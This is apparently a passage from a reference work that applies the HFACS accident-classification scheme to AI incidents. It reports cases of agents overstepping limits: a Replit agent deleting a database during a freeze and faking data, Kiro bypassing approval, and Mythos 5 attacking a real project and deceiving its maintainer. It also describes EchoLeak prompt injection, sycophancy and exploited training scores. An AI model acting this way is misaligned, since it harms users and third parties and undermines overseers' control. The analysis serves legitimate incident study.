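A coder can fill the first level of HFACS by treating the model as the operator. The coder records the deletion as the agent's unsafe act, then moves to the higher levels, as with a pilot. This is useful in practice because the Department of Defense rules require at least one precondition for every unsafe act, so the coder could not stop at "the agent broke the freeze" and would have to look at its training, instructions and tools. Ezell and colleagues partly take this approach by sorting agents' cognitive errors into four categories.

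Critics can object that applying the HFACS definitions to a model invites anthropomorphism, because the coder may credit the model with judgement and wilful disregard. For example, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an automatically generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the tool as having fabricated data "to cover up the error". In The Register's chronology, however, Lemkin complained about fake data before he reported the deletion, so at least some of the fabrication had another cause.

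Treating the model as the operator can also shift blame from people. If a company records that its agent violated a freeze, the company looks like the victim of a disobedient employee, even though it chose what the agent could access. This resembles the person approach that Reason criticised, except that the individual blamed cannot bear responsibility. Wang and colleagues recount that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. Classifying Kiro's action as a violation would obscure that Amazon's own permissions allowed it to bypass the approval.

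### The model as equipment

Stanton's coding of the Tempe crash instead placed the software in the technological environment. This keeps responsibility with people, but it means a person must have committed the unsafe act. In the Replit case, the only person near the event who could have done so is Lemkin, who let an agent work where it could reach live data. That may have been a poor decision, but treating it as the unsafe act makes the deletion part of his environment.

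Specialists in human reliability analysis face the same choice. They estimate how likely people are to fail at a task, usually by taking a standard value for that type of task and adjusting it for context, such as training or equipment. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) found that AI does not fit neatly into the existing task types and context factors. An analyst could count it as software under equipment quality, or as part of task complexity or operator training. If analysts came to see AI as more like a person, they could count it under teamwork, though the paper calls this science fiction for now. Under any of these options, AI only changes the chance of human error and has no error rate of its own. The standard values also predate such systems, so Skogstad, Boring and Hayes would prefer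 new task types and context factors.

Changes in the model and in people's work also make analysis difficult. Nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of a model with billions of parameters, and if the model keeps learning, an analysis of it soon becomes outdated. People who supervise a reliable system may intervene less and less until they are no longer really in control, and analysts can easily overestimate how well those supervisors would take over. AI may also alter staffing, skills and professional status, which can indirectly affect reliability in ways the usual methods can miss.

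Skogstad and colleagues think analysis is much more straightforward after an accident, because the analyst already knows the outcome and how every system behaved. That should favour HFACS, which investigators use mainly after accidents. But an analyst can know the outcome and still lack the evidence to choose between an error and a violation, as in the Replit case.

The earlier *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) applies the language of error to the people who build and deploy AI. It states that an AI system has no mind and that its purpose remains with the humans who deploy it. It defines an omission as not doing something that should have been done and a commission as doing something that should not have been done. It associates omissions with flaws in design and commissions with flaws in implementation, and lists 28 factors, 14 of each kind.

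| Stage | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 6, such as leaving out some situations the system will meet | 5, such as using a deficient sensor |
| Processing | 4, such as failing to stop after an error condition | 4, such as using logic unsuited to the task |
| Output | 4, such as providing no way to consult a human | 5, such as a harmful interaction with another technological system |

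The analyst checks the stages in order, considering a processing error only after ruling out input faults, and an output error only after ruling out both. This method gives more technical detail than HFACS. In the Tempe crash, the missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks would count as an excluded situation, and the disabled Volvo braking as an interaction with another system. HFACS puts both under "technological environment". But Chanda and Banerjee classified the crash as insufficient processing. They relied on press reports and wrote that the software had failed to predict the collision in time. The NTSB found that the software had predicted the collision and then held back the brakes.

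The paper acknowledges that its categories are not airtight, and some of its examples show this. It attributes the two Boeing 737 Max crashes to deficient hardware because the flight-control software acted on a single faulty sensor reading. It also mentions that the software could have drawn on other instruments, which would make the fault an omitted source of information. In addition, none of the 28 factors covers an agent that receives an instruction and acts against it. An analyst classifying the Replit deletion could choose the failure to stop after an error condition or the lack of a way to consult a human, but could not record that the agent acted against the freeze.

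### Categories of behaviour

A coder can also keep the act categories but use them only to describe what a system did, as Wang and colleagues do. They examined 695 incidents from two public repositories and derived 12 failure modes from observable evidence in the source reports, leaving out inferred intentions and mental states. They place the Replit deletion under "insufficient control", meaning that a user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. This category describes the user's control over the agent, so it would apply regardless of what happened inside the model.

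The phrase "acted against an instruction in its input" is not anthropomorphic, because it implies no more about a mind than "braked late" does about a car. It can still draw blame away from the people behind the act, so a coder should also add an entry for whoever granted the access. Wang and colleagues likewise hold that those who configured the deployment are partly responsible. They add that a prohibition in a prompt is a request and cannot serve as a boundary, which shifts attention from the agent's disobedience to the lack of anything to block the act.

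A coder can then no longer record whether a breach was wilful. For a pilot that would be a serious loss, because discipline and supervision depend on it. For a model, the coder can still establish most of what matters in practice from the log, which can show whether the instruction was missing from the input, present but never mentioned in the agent's output, or acknowledged and then overridden. An engineer would repair the scaffolding in the first case and consider training or an external block in the other two. Neutral wording such as "departure from an instruction" suits these entries better than "violation" or even "known deviation", which still implies that the model knew it was deviating.

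Under this approach, a coder working from public accounts of the Replit deletion can record only that the agent deleted production data after the user had ordered a freeze, and that its permissions allowed it to do so. Without the log, the coder cannot tell whether the freeze order was in the model's input when the command ran, or whether the agent's output had acknowledged the order before then.

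## Preconditions: training, prompts and tools

The permissions that let Replit's agent reach live data were in place before it acted. HFACS puts such conditions at its second level, the preconditions for unsafe acts. Of the HFACS levels, this one fits a trained model worst.

Most HFACS preconditions are temporary or external. A tired pilot can sleep, and replacing a misleading altimeter doesn't change the pilot. Training, however, creates the operator, in this case the model, by setting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Other people chose the data, the training objective and the standing instructions earlier, often at a different company from the one that uses the model. Their choices affect every copy of the model.

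### Automation codes in the Defense Department's HFACS

The US Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard share version 8.0 of HFACS under the Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data*. This version has 51 precondition codes. Of these, 27 describe an individual's mental or physical condition, from distraction to the effects of gravitational forces. The others cover the physical environment (eight codes), the technological environment (eight), training (five) and teamwork (three).

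Automation comes into several codes, at more than one level:

| Code | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system created a hazardous condition | Technological environment | The design, function, reliability or logic of an automated system impaired performance |
| Instrumentation and warning system issues | Technological environment | Poor displays or alarms, including alarms so frequent that people stop responding |
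| Inattention | Mental awareness | A loss of alertness, which may come from over-reliance on automation |
| Overconfidence | State of mind | An unreasonably high estimate of one's own ability or of the equipment's |
| Organisational perceptions of materiel resources | Organisational climate | Too much or too little confidence in equipment across an organisation |

The Department of Defense codes cover automation only through its effect on a person. Under a strict reading, the first code does not apply to an agent that deleted a database while nobody was watching, because the agent's behaviour did not affect anyone's actions beforehand. Under a more lenient reading it does apply, but that one code would then cover almost everything that can go wrong inside a learned system, as in the Tempe crash.

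One of the department's coding rules is helpful for AI incidents. Anyone who uses a technological environment code must also work out which organisational codes for resources and policy apply, such as the purchase of unsuitable equipment, which stops a coder from blaming the technology and going no further. Another rule is unhelpful because it pairs every unsafe act with a precondition that must concern the individual. This pushes a coder who treats the model as the operator towards codes for human mental states.

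Some of those codes have a rough counterpart in a model. "Task saturation" means a person had more information than they could process in the time available, which resembles the state of an agent whose input has grown too long. An investigator could test the resemblance by shortening the input and running the model again. Most of the other codes are less promising, and some, such as fatigue and low oxygen, have no counterpart. The department also tells investigators to consult a medical professional before using any state-of-mind code.

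### Training as a precondition

The Department of Defense codes for training look more suitable, but they depend on distinguishing the trainee from the course. If a person fails to learn the material in an adequate course, the coder records a precondition of that person, not a fault in the course. An investigator can judge the course partly by how its other graduates perform.

Training creates the model, so there is no separate trainee who might have failed to absorb it. Other copies of the model cannot serve as a comparison group because they all came from the same training run. Developers, unlike flight schools, can train another model with one change to the training and compare the two, but this is expensive for a large model and outside investigators can rarely do it.

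The code "lack of currency" can fit an AI model and still suggest the wrong remedy. It applies to someone who was once proficient at a task but has not done it for months or years. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because its training data end at a certain point. A pilot regains currency through practice. In September 2024, Anthropic instead added an instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt, the text that the developer supplies with every conversation. The instruction told the model not to describe events after its cutoff date as unverified or as rumours, and simply to tell the user that date. This one edit changed the behaviour of every copy in Anthropic's own interface, but it gave the model no newer knowledge.

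A bad edit to a system prompt spreads just as easily. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a system prompt change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Counts of causes are harder to interpret when incidents share a precondition. When Wiegmann and Shappell counted failures of crew resource management in naval aviation, each mishap involved its own crew and flight. But if 100 people report the same fault in one version of a chatbot, a count of 100 under "system prompt" may reflect one bad edit that reached many users. An analyst would need to count the faulty versions as well as the incidents.

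### A scheme for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose categories that suit these causes better. They cite HFACS as an example from aviation and keep its idea of a chain of causes, but replace its categories. System factors are development and design choices that stay the same wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors are conditions of a particular deployment or task. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and they come last in the chain before the harm.

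The paper's appendix lists 46 causes, which the following table condenses:

| Group | Category | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data | Poisoned, false or misleading data; sensitive data; data that enable misuse; gaps in content; poisoned feedback; feedback that rewards a poor substitute for the real goal or sets the wrong balance between goals |
| | Learning methods | Memorising what the model should not retain; forgetting crucial information; drawing undesirable inferences; reinforcing the wrong behaviour; failing to learn the intended behaviour robustly |
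| | System prompt | Too little detail; wording that encourages undesirable behaviour |
| | Scaffolding | Code that does not work as intended; code that works poorly, such as a weak filter on inputs |
| Contextual factors | Task definition | Vague instructions; limits on time or other resources; conflicting instructions |
| | Tools | Tools that the agent cannot use; tools that malfunction; no view of a tool's errors; tools open to attack |
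| | Information | Inaccessible, missing or poor information; sources open to malicious inputs; sensitive data within reach |
| Cognitive errors | Observation | Wrong expectations; overlooking relevant information; focusing on irrelevant information; too little memory |
| | Understanding | Conclusions from insufficient or misleading information or from wrong assumptions; misinterpretation |
| | Decision-making | Misreading what the user or developer wanted; choosing the wrong goal; losing track of the goal; an unworkable plan; too few alternatives; poor criteria for choosing |
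| | Action execution | Taking no action; not responding to errors along the way; carrying out an action incorrectly |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the contextual group with a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's order history. The agent usually gives good recommendations, but when the company's database limits the number of requests, the agent cannot retrieve the history and gives generic advice. Retraining the model would not help, because the fault lies in its access to information.

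Their example for the cognitive group is a coding assistant that adds payments to a web application. The assistant makes an error of observation if it overlooks an existing function and plans a duplicate, and an error of understanding if it misinterprets what a subscription is and never writes code for repeat billing. It makes an error of decision-making if it builds its own form for card details instead of using the payment company's safer one, and an error of execution if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments.

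Ezell and colleagues define the cognitive categories as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour and do not assume human-like thought. Some of the 46 causes are hard to reconcile with that definition. A coder can see "fails to carry out the action" in a log, but "gets distracted from its goal" and "has an incorrect expectation" are explanations of the logged behaviour, and several such explanations may fit the same output. A model's written reasoning can help the coder choose between them, but it is imperfect evidence.

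The boundary between system and context is also unclear. A reward function, the rule that scores a model's behaviour in training, is part of how developers built the system, but it also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy, or to use both. This is sensible for a single investigation, but it makes totals from different analysts harder to compare.

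The appendix also omits excessive access, which the main text lists among the problems with tools. An agent has excessive access when it has more tools or wider permissions than its task requires. This contributed to the PocketOS deletion and to the outage that followed from Amazon's Kiro agent, and it is often easier to document than anything about the model. A coder who used the appendix as a checklist could therefore miss an important cause.

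### Matching the scheme to the HFACS levels

Ezell and colleagues do not map their categories onto HFACS. The table below maps each cause to the HFACS category a coder would choose if the agent were a person, and several rows are debatable.

| Category for AI agents | Closest place in HFACS | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training and feedback data, learning methods | Preconditions (the Defense Department's training codes) | Training created the operator, and its faults affect every copy |
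| System prompt | Unsafe supervision (poor guidance) or organisational process (poor procedures) | The prompt is also part of the agent's input at every step |
| Scaffolding | Preconditions (technological environment) | Scaffolding is part of the agent as well as its surroundings |
| Task definition | Unsafe supervision (poor guidance or planning) | The person who set the task may be a customer with no supervisory role |
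| Tools | Preconditions (technological environment) | Excessive access is a decision that someone made, not a defect in the tool |
| Information | Preconditions (physical or technological environment) | An attacker may have written the information |
| Observation | Unsafe acts (skill-based or perceptual error) | The log may not show which inputs influenced the output |
| Understanding | Unsafe acts (perceptual or decision error) | The same output may fit either |
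| Decision-making | Unsafe acts (decision error) | There is no separate category for violations |
| Action execution | Unsafe acts (skill-based error) | The match is close |
| None | Unsafe supervision (failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations) | There is no entry for people who oversee the agent |
| None | Organisational influences (resources, climate) | There is no entry for budgets, deadlines or culture |

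The scheme covers technical factors in much more detail than HFACS, separating training, prompts, scaffolding, tools and information where HFACS has one category for the technological environment. It also avoids the question of whether a model can commit a violation. If an agent acts against an instruction, analysts can code this as choosing the wrong goal, which does not imply wilful disregard.

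Neither the main text nor the appendix has separate categories for supervision and organisation. Some of the 46 causes result from managers' decisions, but the entries describe only the resulting flaw. For example, "Poor input sanitisation" records that a filter was weak, but not whether a manager knew this and released the product anyway.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the loss. The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer over his home network, walked away and forgot that it was running. The agent then changed the system and left the computer unusable. A coder using the scheme could record excessive access and a decision-making error, but the scheme has no entry for the lack of supervision, which HFACS would require the coder to consider.

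The upper HFACS levels are valuable because they prompt the coder to look for the people and decisions behind an incident, whereas a coder could complete all 11 categories of this scheme without naming either. Defenders of the scheme could reply that it is meant to explain why an agent behaved as it did, and that investigators can trace each system factor back to the people responsible. The change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend developers keep would help investigators do this, but the scheme itself does not prompt them to try.

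### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that could lead Copilot to disclose confidential data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through material it reads rather than through the user's request.

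Researchers at the security company Aim Labs reported the weakness to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Windows Central. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* says Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready in April but delayed it after its engineers found further weaknesses in May. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's database entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives a publication date of 11 June and a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft says no attacker obtained customers' data, so under the OECD's definitions EchoLeak was a hazard and not an incident.

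Public information supports some of the possible codes much better than others:

| Group | What public facts support | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The scaffolding did not stop the malicious input or the harmful output | How the filters worked, why they failed, and whether the model's training contributed |
| Contextual factors | Copilot could read an inbox to which an outsider could send text | Which other emails would have had the same effect |
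| Cognitive errors | Copilot could follow the hidden instructions and disclose data | Whether the error was one of understanding or of decision-making |

The last row matters most for choosing a fix. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, which the scheme would class as an error of decision-making. The leaked data would look the same in both cases. In the first case, developers could mark more clearly which text comes from outside. In the second, clearer marking would achieve little, and they would need to train the model to give such text a lower priority or block the disclosure with a control outside the model. Ezell and colleagues leave open which error occurred because Microsoft has not published the logs, the model's written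 reasoning or the details of its defences.

The official vulnerability records do not resolve it either. INCIBE's entry lists the weakness as command injection, while the version in the vulnerability database GCVE, which Microsoft updated in February 2026, lists the broader category of injection. Both describe how harmful text gets into a system, but not what the model did with it.

A coder using HFACS would have trouble earlier, at the level of unsafe acts, because the user did nothing and the attacker does not belong to the organisation under investigation. The closest Department of Defense code for an outsider's action comes under the physical environment and covers animals and people from outside the department, such as a driver who runs a red light. An attacker's email would therefore get the same code as an animal on a runway, although an attacker can study the defences and adapt to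 them.

Copilot remained exposed to prompt injection after EchoLeak was fixed. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reported SearchLeak, another Copilot weakness involving prompt injection.

Harmful context need not come from an attacker. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that took an unauthorised action after reading ordinary content during routine work. The user had not pressured the agent, and nobody had written the content to manipulate it. The five information problems in Ezell and colleagues' appendix do not fit this case well, because they concern information that is missing, poor, sensitive or open to malicious input. The closest match is a cognitive code for giving unjustified attention to a piece of information. To show that the content contributed to the action and did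 not merely precede it, an investigator would have to run the agent repeatedly with and without the content and compare how often it took the action.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came about.

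OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the result depends on how each signal is weighted. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

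Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Changes that are harmless individually can combine badly. Suppose a flattering answer scores three points lower than a frank one on the main training signal, and two changes each add two points for flattery. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals. Either change alone leaves flattery one point behind, so training still discourages it, but both together put it one point ahead, so training encourages it. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal.

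OpenAI's tests of the combined model also missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

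This case has no obvious unsafe act. The Department of Defense procedure starts with what the operator did or failed to do, which a coder could identify in different ways. If each flattering reply counts as an unsafe act, there may be millions of them, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki of OpenAI's first statement. Most of those replies would be trivial on their own. If the unsafe act was the decision to release the update, the operator was a person or committee at OpenAI. The model's training then becomes part of what they misjudged, rather than a precondition of the model's behaviour. The second coding seems more useful because it identifies a decision that the company can make differently next time.

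Under the scheme for AI agents, the coder can skip the unsafe act and start with system factors. Two entries in the appendix fit, one for feedback that rewards a poor substitute for the real goal, with human approval as its example, and one for a bad balance between goals. But a list of factors cannot show that they did harm only in combination. A coder who ticked user feedback, memory and fresher data would imply that all three changes were faulty, when each may have been acceptable without the others.

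It is also uncertain whether the combination was the cause. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later post attributed the behaviour to several changes, in cautious wording such as "may have played a part". OpenAI could test whether the combination was responsible by training a version of the model with each possible set of changes. Three changes would require eight versions, ranging from none of the changes to all three. The post reports no such comparison. A careful coder would therefore mark the release, the sycophantic behaviour and the gap in testing as established, and the interaction between the changes as a hypothesis.

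### Preconditions borrowed from the workplace

Some human preconditions may still help predict what agents do. *Workerville* (2026) tests this with a benchmark in which agents carry out the same tasks under different organisational conditions, such as how a supervisor treats the agent and how its peers behave. Abusive supervisors and badly behaved peers affected the agents' behaviour in ways consistent with research on harmful conduct by human employees.

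This result is a reason to keep the HFACS categories for teamwork and supervision when the operator is a model. An investigator of an incident with several agents should look at what the other agents wrote, much as an air crash investigator looks at what the co-pilot said. But *Workerville* also found cases in which the human and agent mechanisms differed, so the same remedy may not work for both even when their behaviour is similar. Counselling may help an employee whose manager is abusive, whereas an engineer could remove the abusive messages from an agent's input or memory and run it again. The evidence comes from a controlled benchmark, so it shows that such conditions can affect agents but not how often they contribute to real incidents.

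### Is there an HFACS for AI systems?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of HFACS for AI systems in general. Searches for one mostly find research that uses AI to apply the existing scheme. For example, *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trains a language model to assign HFACS codes to aviation accidents using NTSB records. *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification* (Plioutsias and Sarkar, 2026) has a similar aim. In this work, AI classifies the acts of human operators. Other researchers have used HFACS to study remotely controlled ships, but they too apply it to the ships' human operators.

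*Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 years of work in aviation, rail, shipping and road transport. It describes adaptations of HFACS for aircraft maintenance, air traffic control, railway dispatching, polar navigation and hazardous road transport, but none for AI systems. It lists reliance on automation, algorithmic bias and human-AI collaboration as subjects that future versions should represent better. Because the review covers only transport, it could have missed an AI version from another field.

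In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) suggest extending another framework, which analyses work in terms of people, technology and organisation. Adding AI to the old categories may not be enough, as Skogstad and colleagues argued about human reliability analysis.

One obstacle is the lack of well-investigated cases. HFACS grew out of hundreds of investigated accidents. Ezell and colleagues work through only one case in detail, and much of the evidence for it is missing. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that new kinds of agents may need new categories.

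In the meantime, a coder can combine the two schemes by replacing the HFACS preconditions with the system and contextual factors and keeping the upper two HFACS levels for people. Each system factor would need two extra entries, one for the affected model versions and one for the organisation that controlled the factor. Both entries are easy to fill in for the sycophancy update, because OpenAI trained the model, wrote its system prompt and ran the product. They are harder to fill in when one company builds an agent on another's model and a third company connects it to its own data.

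## Supervision and organisational influences

The upper two levels of HFACS cover supervisors and senior managers, who were usually not present at the accident. Supervisors decide who does which task and under what conditions, while senior managers set the budgets, rules and expectations that supervisors work within. Most AI incidents also have such people in the background, but they often work for different organisations, and it can be unclear which of them was supervising what. These levels can therefore be harder to apply to AI than their focus on people suggests.

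### The seven categories

The table below gives an AI example for each category at these two levels. Several examples come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the company's models had acted against real computer systems during security tests. That document describes problems with training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns scores during reinforcement learning. Another example comes from *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters.

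| Level | Category | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision | Anthropic checked most evaluations only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| | Planned inappropriate operations | A testing company set a model to attack a fictional target that shared its name with a real website |
| | Failure to correct a known problem | According to a former employee, Meta ignored its own researchers' findings that Instagram's algorithms affected teenage girls' mental health |
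| | Supervisory violation | A manager knowingly gives an agent access that company rules forbid (an invented case) |
| Organisational influences | Resource management | Anthropic produced training environments faster than it could check them |
| | Organisational climate | Uber had an inadequate safety culture when its test car killed a pedestrian |
| | Organisational process | OpenAI's release checks for GPT-4o included no test for sycophancy |

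Some of these examples could fit more than one category. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged certain training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. "Failure to correct a known problem" does not quite fit, because a reviewer who believes an alarm is false does not know there is a problem. Inadequate supervision fits better if one reviewer was careless, and organisational process fits better if the criteria for dismissing a flag were too loose for everyone. Anthropic is tightening the criteria, which suggests the latter.

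### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, partly to find out whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent tries to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and outputs.

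AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

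AISI gave several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

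### Three meanings of supervision

In an air squadron, the supervisor is the person in charge of the pilot. In an AI incident, "supervision" can mean managing the people who watch a system, overseeing the model itself, or managing the team that built it. Each meaning puts someone or something different in the pilot's position, which changes what counts as the unsafe act and what counts as the supervisory failure above it.

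| Meaning of supervision | Who or what is the operator | Unsafe act in the AISI case | Supervisory failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the people who watch the system | AISI staff running the evaluation | They did not notice the agents' activity for up to three days | Inadequate supervision: managers let the test run without purpose-built monitoring | Provide live monitoring and assign someone to respond |
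| Overseeing the model | Mythos 5 | It acted against a real software project | Planned inappropriate operations: AISI gave it a very hard task, open internet access and no instruction to avoid outsiders | Restrict the network, state the limits and check that the task is solvable |
| Managing the team that built the model | Anthropic staff who reviewed training environments | They let environments that rewarded cheating stay in use | Inadequate supervision: managers did not catch mistaken dismissals of flags | Tighten the review of training environments |

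These codings are compatible because they describe different people's work. The last is the least certain, since Anthropic only suspects that flawed training environments contributed. In a database, the first and last would both add one to the count for "inadequate supervision", although the remedy is better monitoring at a government institute in the first case and better quality control at a company in the last. A coder therefore needs to record who or what the operator was before choosing a supervision code.

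### Coding the test at all four levels

The coding below is original to this reference. It treats Mythos 5 as the operator and adds the organisation that controlled each cause.

| Level | Category | Cause | Organisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Decision error | Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project by deceiving its maintainer | Not applicable | The act is established, the category is debatable |
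| Preconditions | Technological environment | The agents had open internet access | AISI | Established |
| | Technological environment | The cyber classifiers were off | AISI, as a trusted tester | Established, but with unknown effect |
| | No close category | A faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits | AISI | Established for some runs only |
| | No close category | Training favoured finishing tasks over weighing evidence | Anthropic | A hypothesis |
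| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | Staff combined open access with disabled classifiers and did not limit whom the agents could contact | AISI | Established |
| | Inadequate supervision | Nobody was watching the runs with suitable monitoring | AISI | Established |
| Organisational influences | Organisational process | AISI did not reassess an old judgement about risk | AISI | Established by its own account |
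| | Resource management | Vetting of training environments fell behind production | Anthropic | Established, but its link to this incident is a hypothesis |

The unsafe act is hard to classify, even though investigators had the transcripts, including the model's reasoning. The task listed out-of-bounds targets but did not mention the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. This omission favours classifying the act as a decision error rather than a violation. On this reading, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation and acted on that.

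AISI's later experiments make the conclusion look less like an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation.

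After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparation for a further harmful action as continuing. The researchers also found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but human developers' projects often contain such files. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

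Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It is hard to classify in HFACS because it falls between sincere misjudgement and knowing disregard. A pilot who keeps finding reasons to believe that the weather will clear is hard to classify for the same reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) judged the conduct more harshly, as "a severe form of dishonesty". A coder who agreed would have nowhere to record the dishonesty, since none of the five HFACS categories of unsafe act covers deceiving someone.

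### Internet access on and safeguards off

An open connection is a precondition, but the decision to open it belongs to a higher level. That decision was supervisory if staff made it for this test, and an organisational process if they were following the institute's usual practice. Both apply here, because open access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and someone still had to plan this one. The same reasoning applies to the classifiers.

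The evidence that internet access was a cause is stronger than the evidence that turning off the classifiers was. Without internet access, the agents could not have contacted a real maintainer. AISI had granted access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. Nobody has shown what the classifiers would have done, and AISI's replays also ran with them off. According to Anthropic, the classifiers block activity such as malware development, so they might have stopped the code but not necessarily the fake accounts.

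The remedies differ too. Testers cannot measure a model's full ability to carry out attacks while classifiers are blocking it, so AISI has good reason to keep switching them off. It has less reason to leave the internet connection unrestricted. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer network controls into its ranges.

An open internet connection can also be coded differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had built all four tests and told the models that they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. The precondition matches the AISI case, but nobody planned it, so the failure to check the configuration is better coded as inadequate supervision. An instruction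 to "justify internet access" would not have prevented these incidents, because the partner believed the models had none.

### Codes that the evidence does not support

The coding omits three of the seven upper-level categories. It includes no supervisory violation because no published account shows a supervisor wilfully breaking a rule. There is also too little evidence to judge the climate at either organisation. AISI says it has strong safety practices, but an organisation's description of itself is weak evidence of its culture. A coder would need interviews or internal messages to assess that culture.

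The code "failure to correct a known problem" is harder to judge. Anthropic had already described motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow goal in system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' behaviour. It had also tried to correct problems in training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of an earlier model's training after the model learned to exploit its scoring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults during that time. HFACS does not specify how much effort distinguishes an unsuccessful attempt to correct a problem from a failure to correct it, so this code is too contentious to keep.

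AISI and Anthropic were both investigating events in which they had a part, whereas the NTSB had no part in the Tempe crash. They have given transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review that could add to the codes assigned here or remove some of them.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The outage that resulted from the use of Amazon's Kiro agent raises a dispute about which HFACS level matters. Wang and colleagues report that the agent had been assigned to fix a bug, so an analyst classifying the incident could treat the agent as the operator and the access it inherited from an engineer as a precondition.

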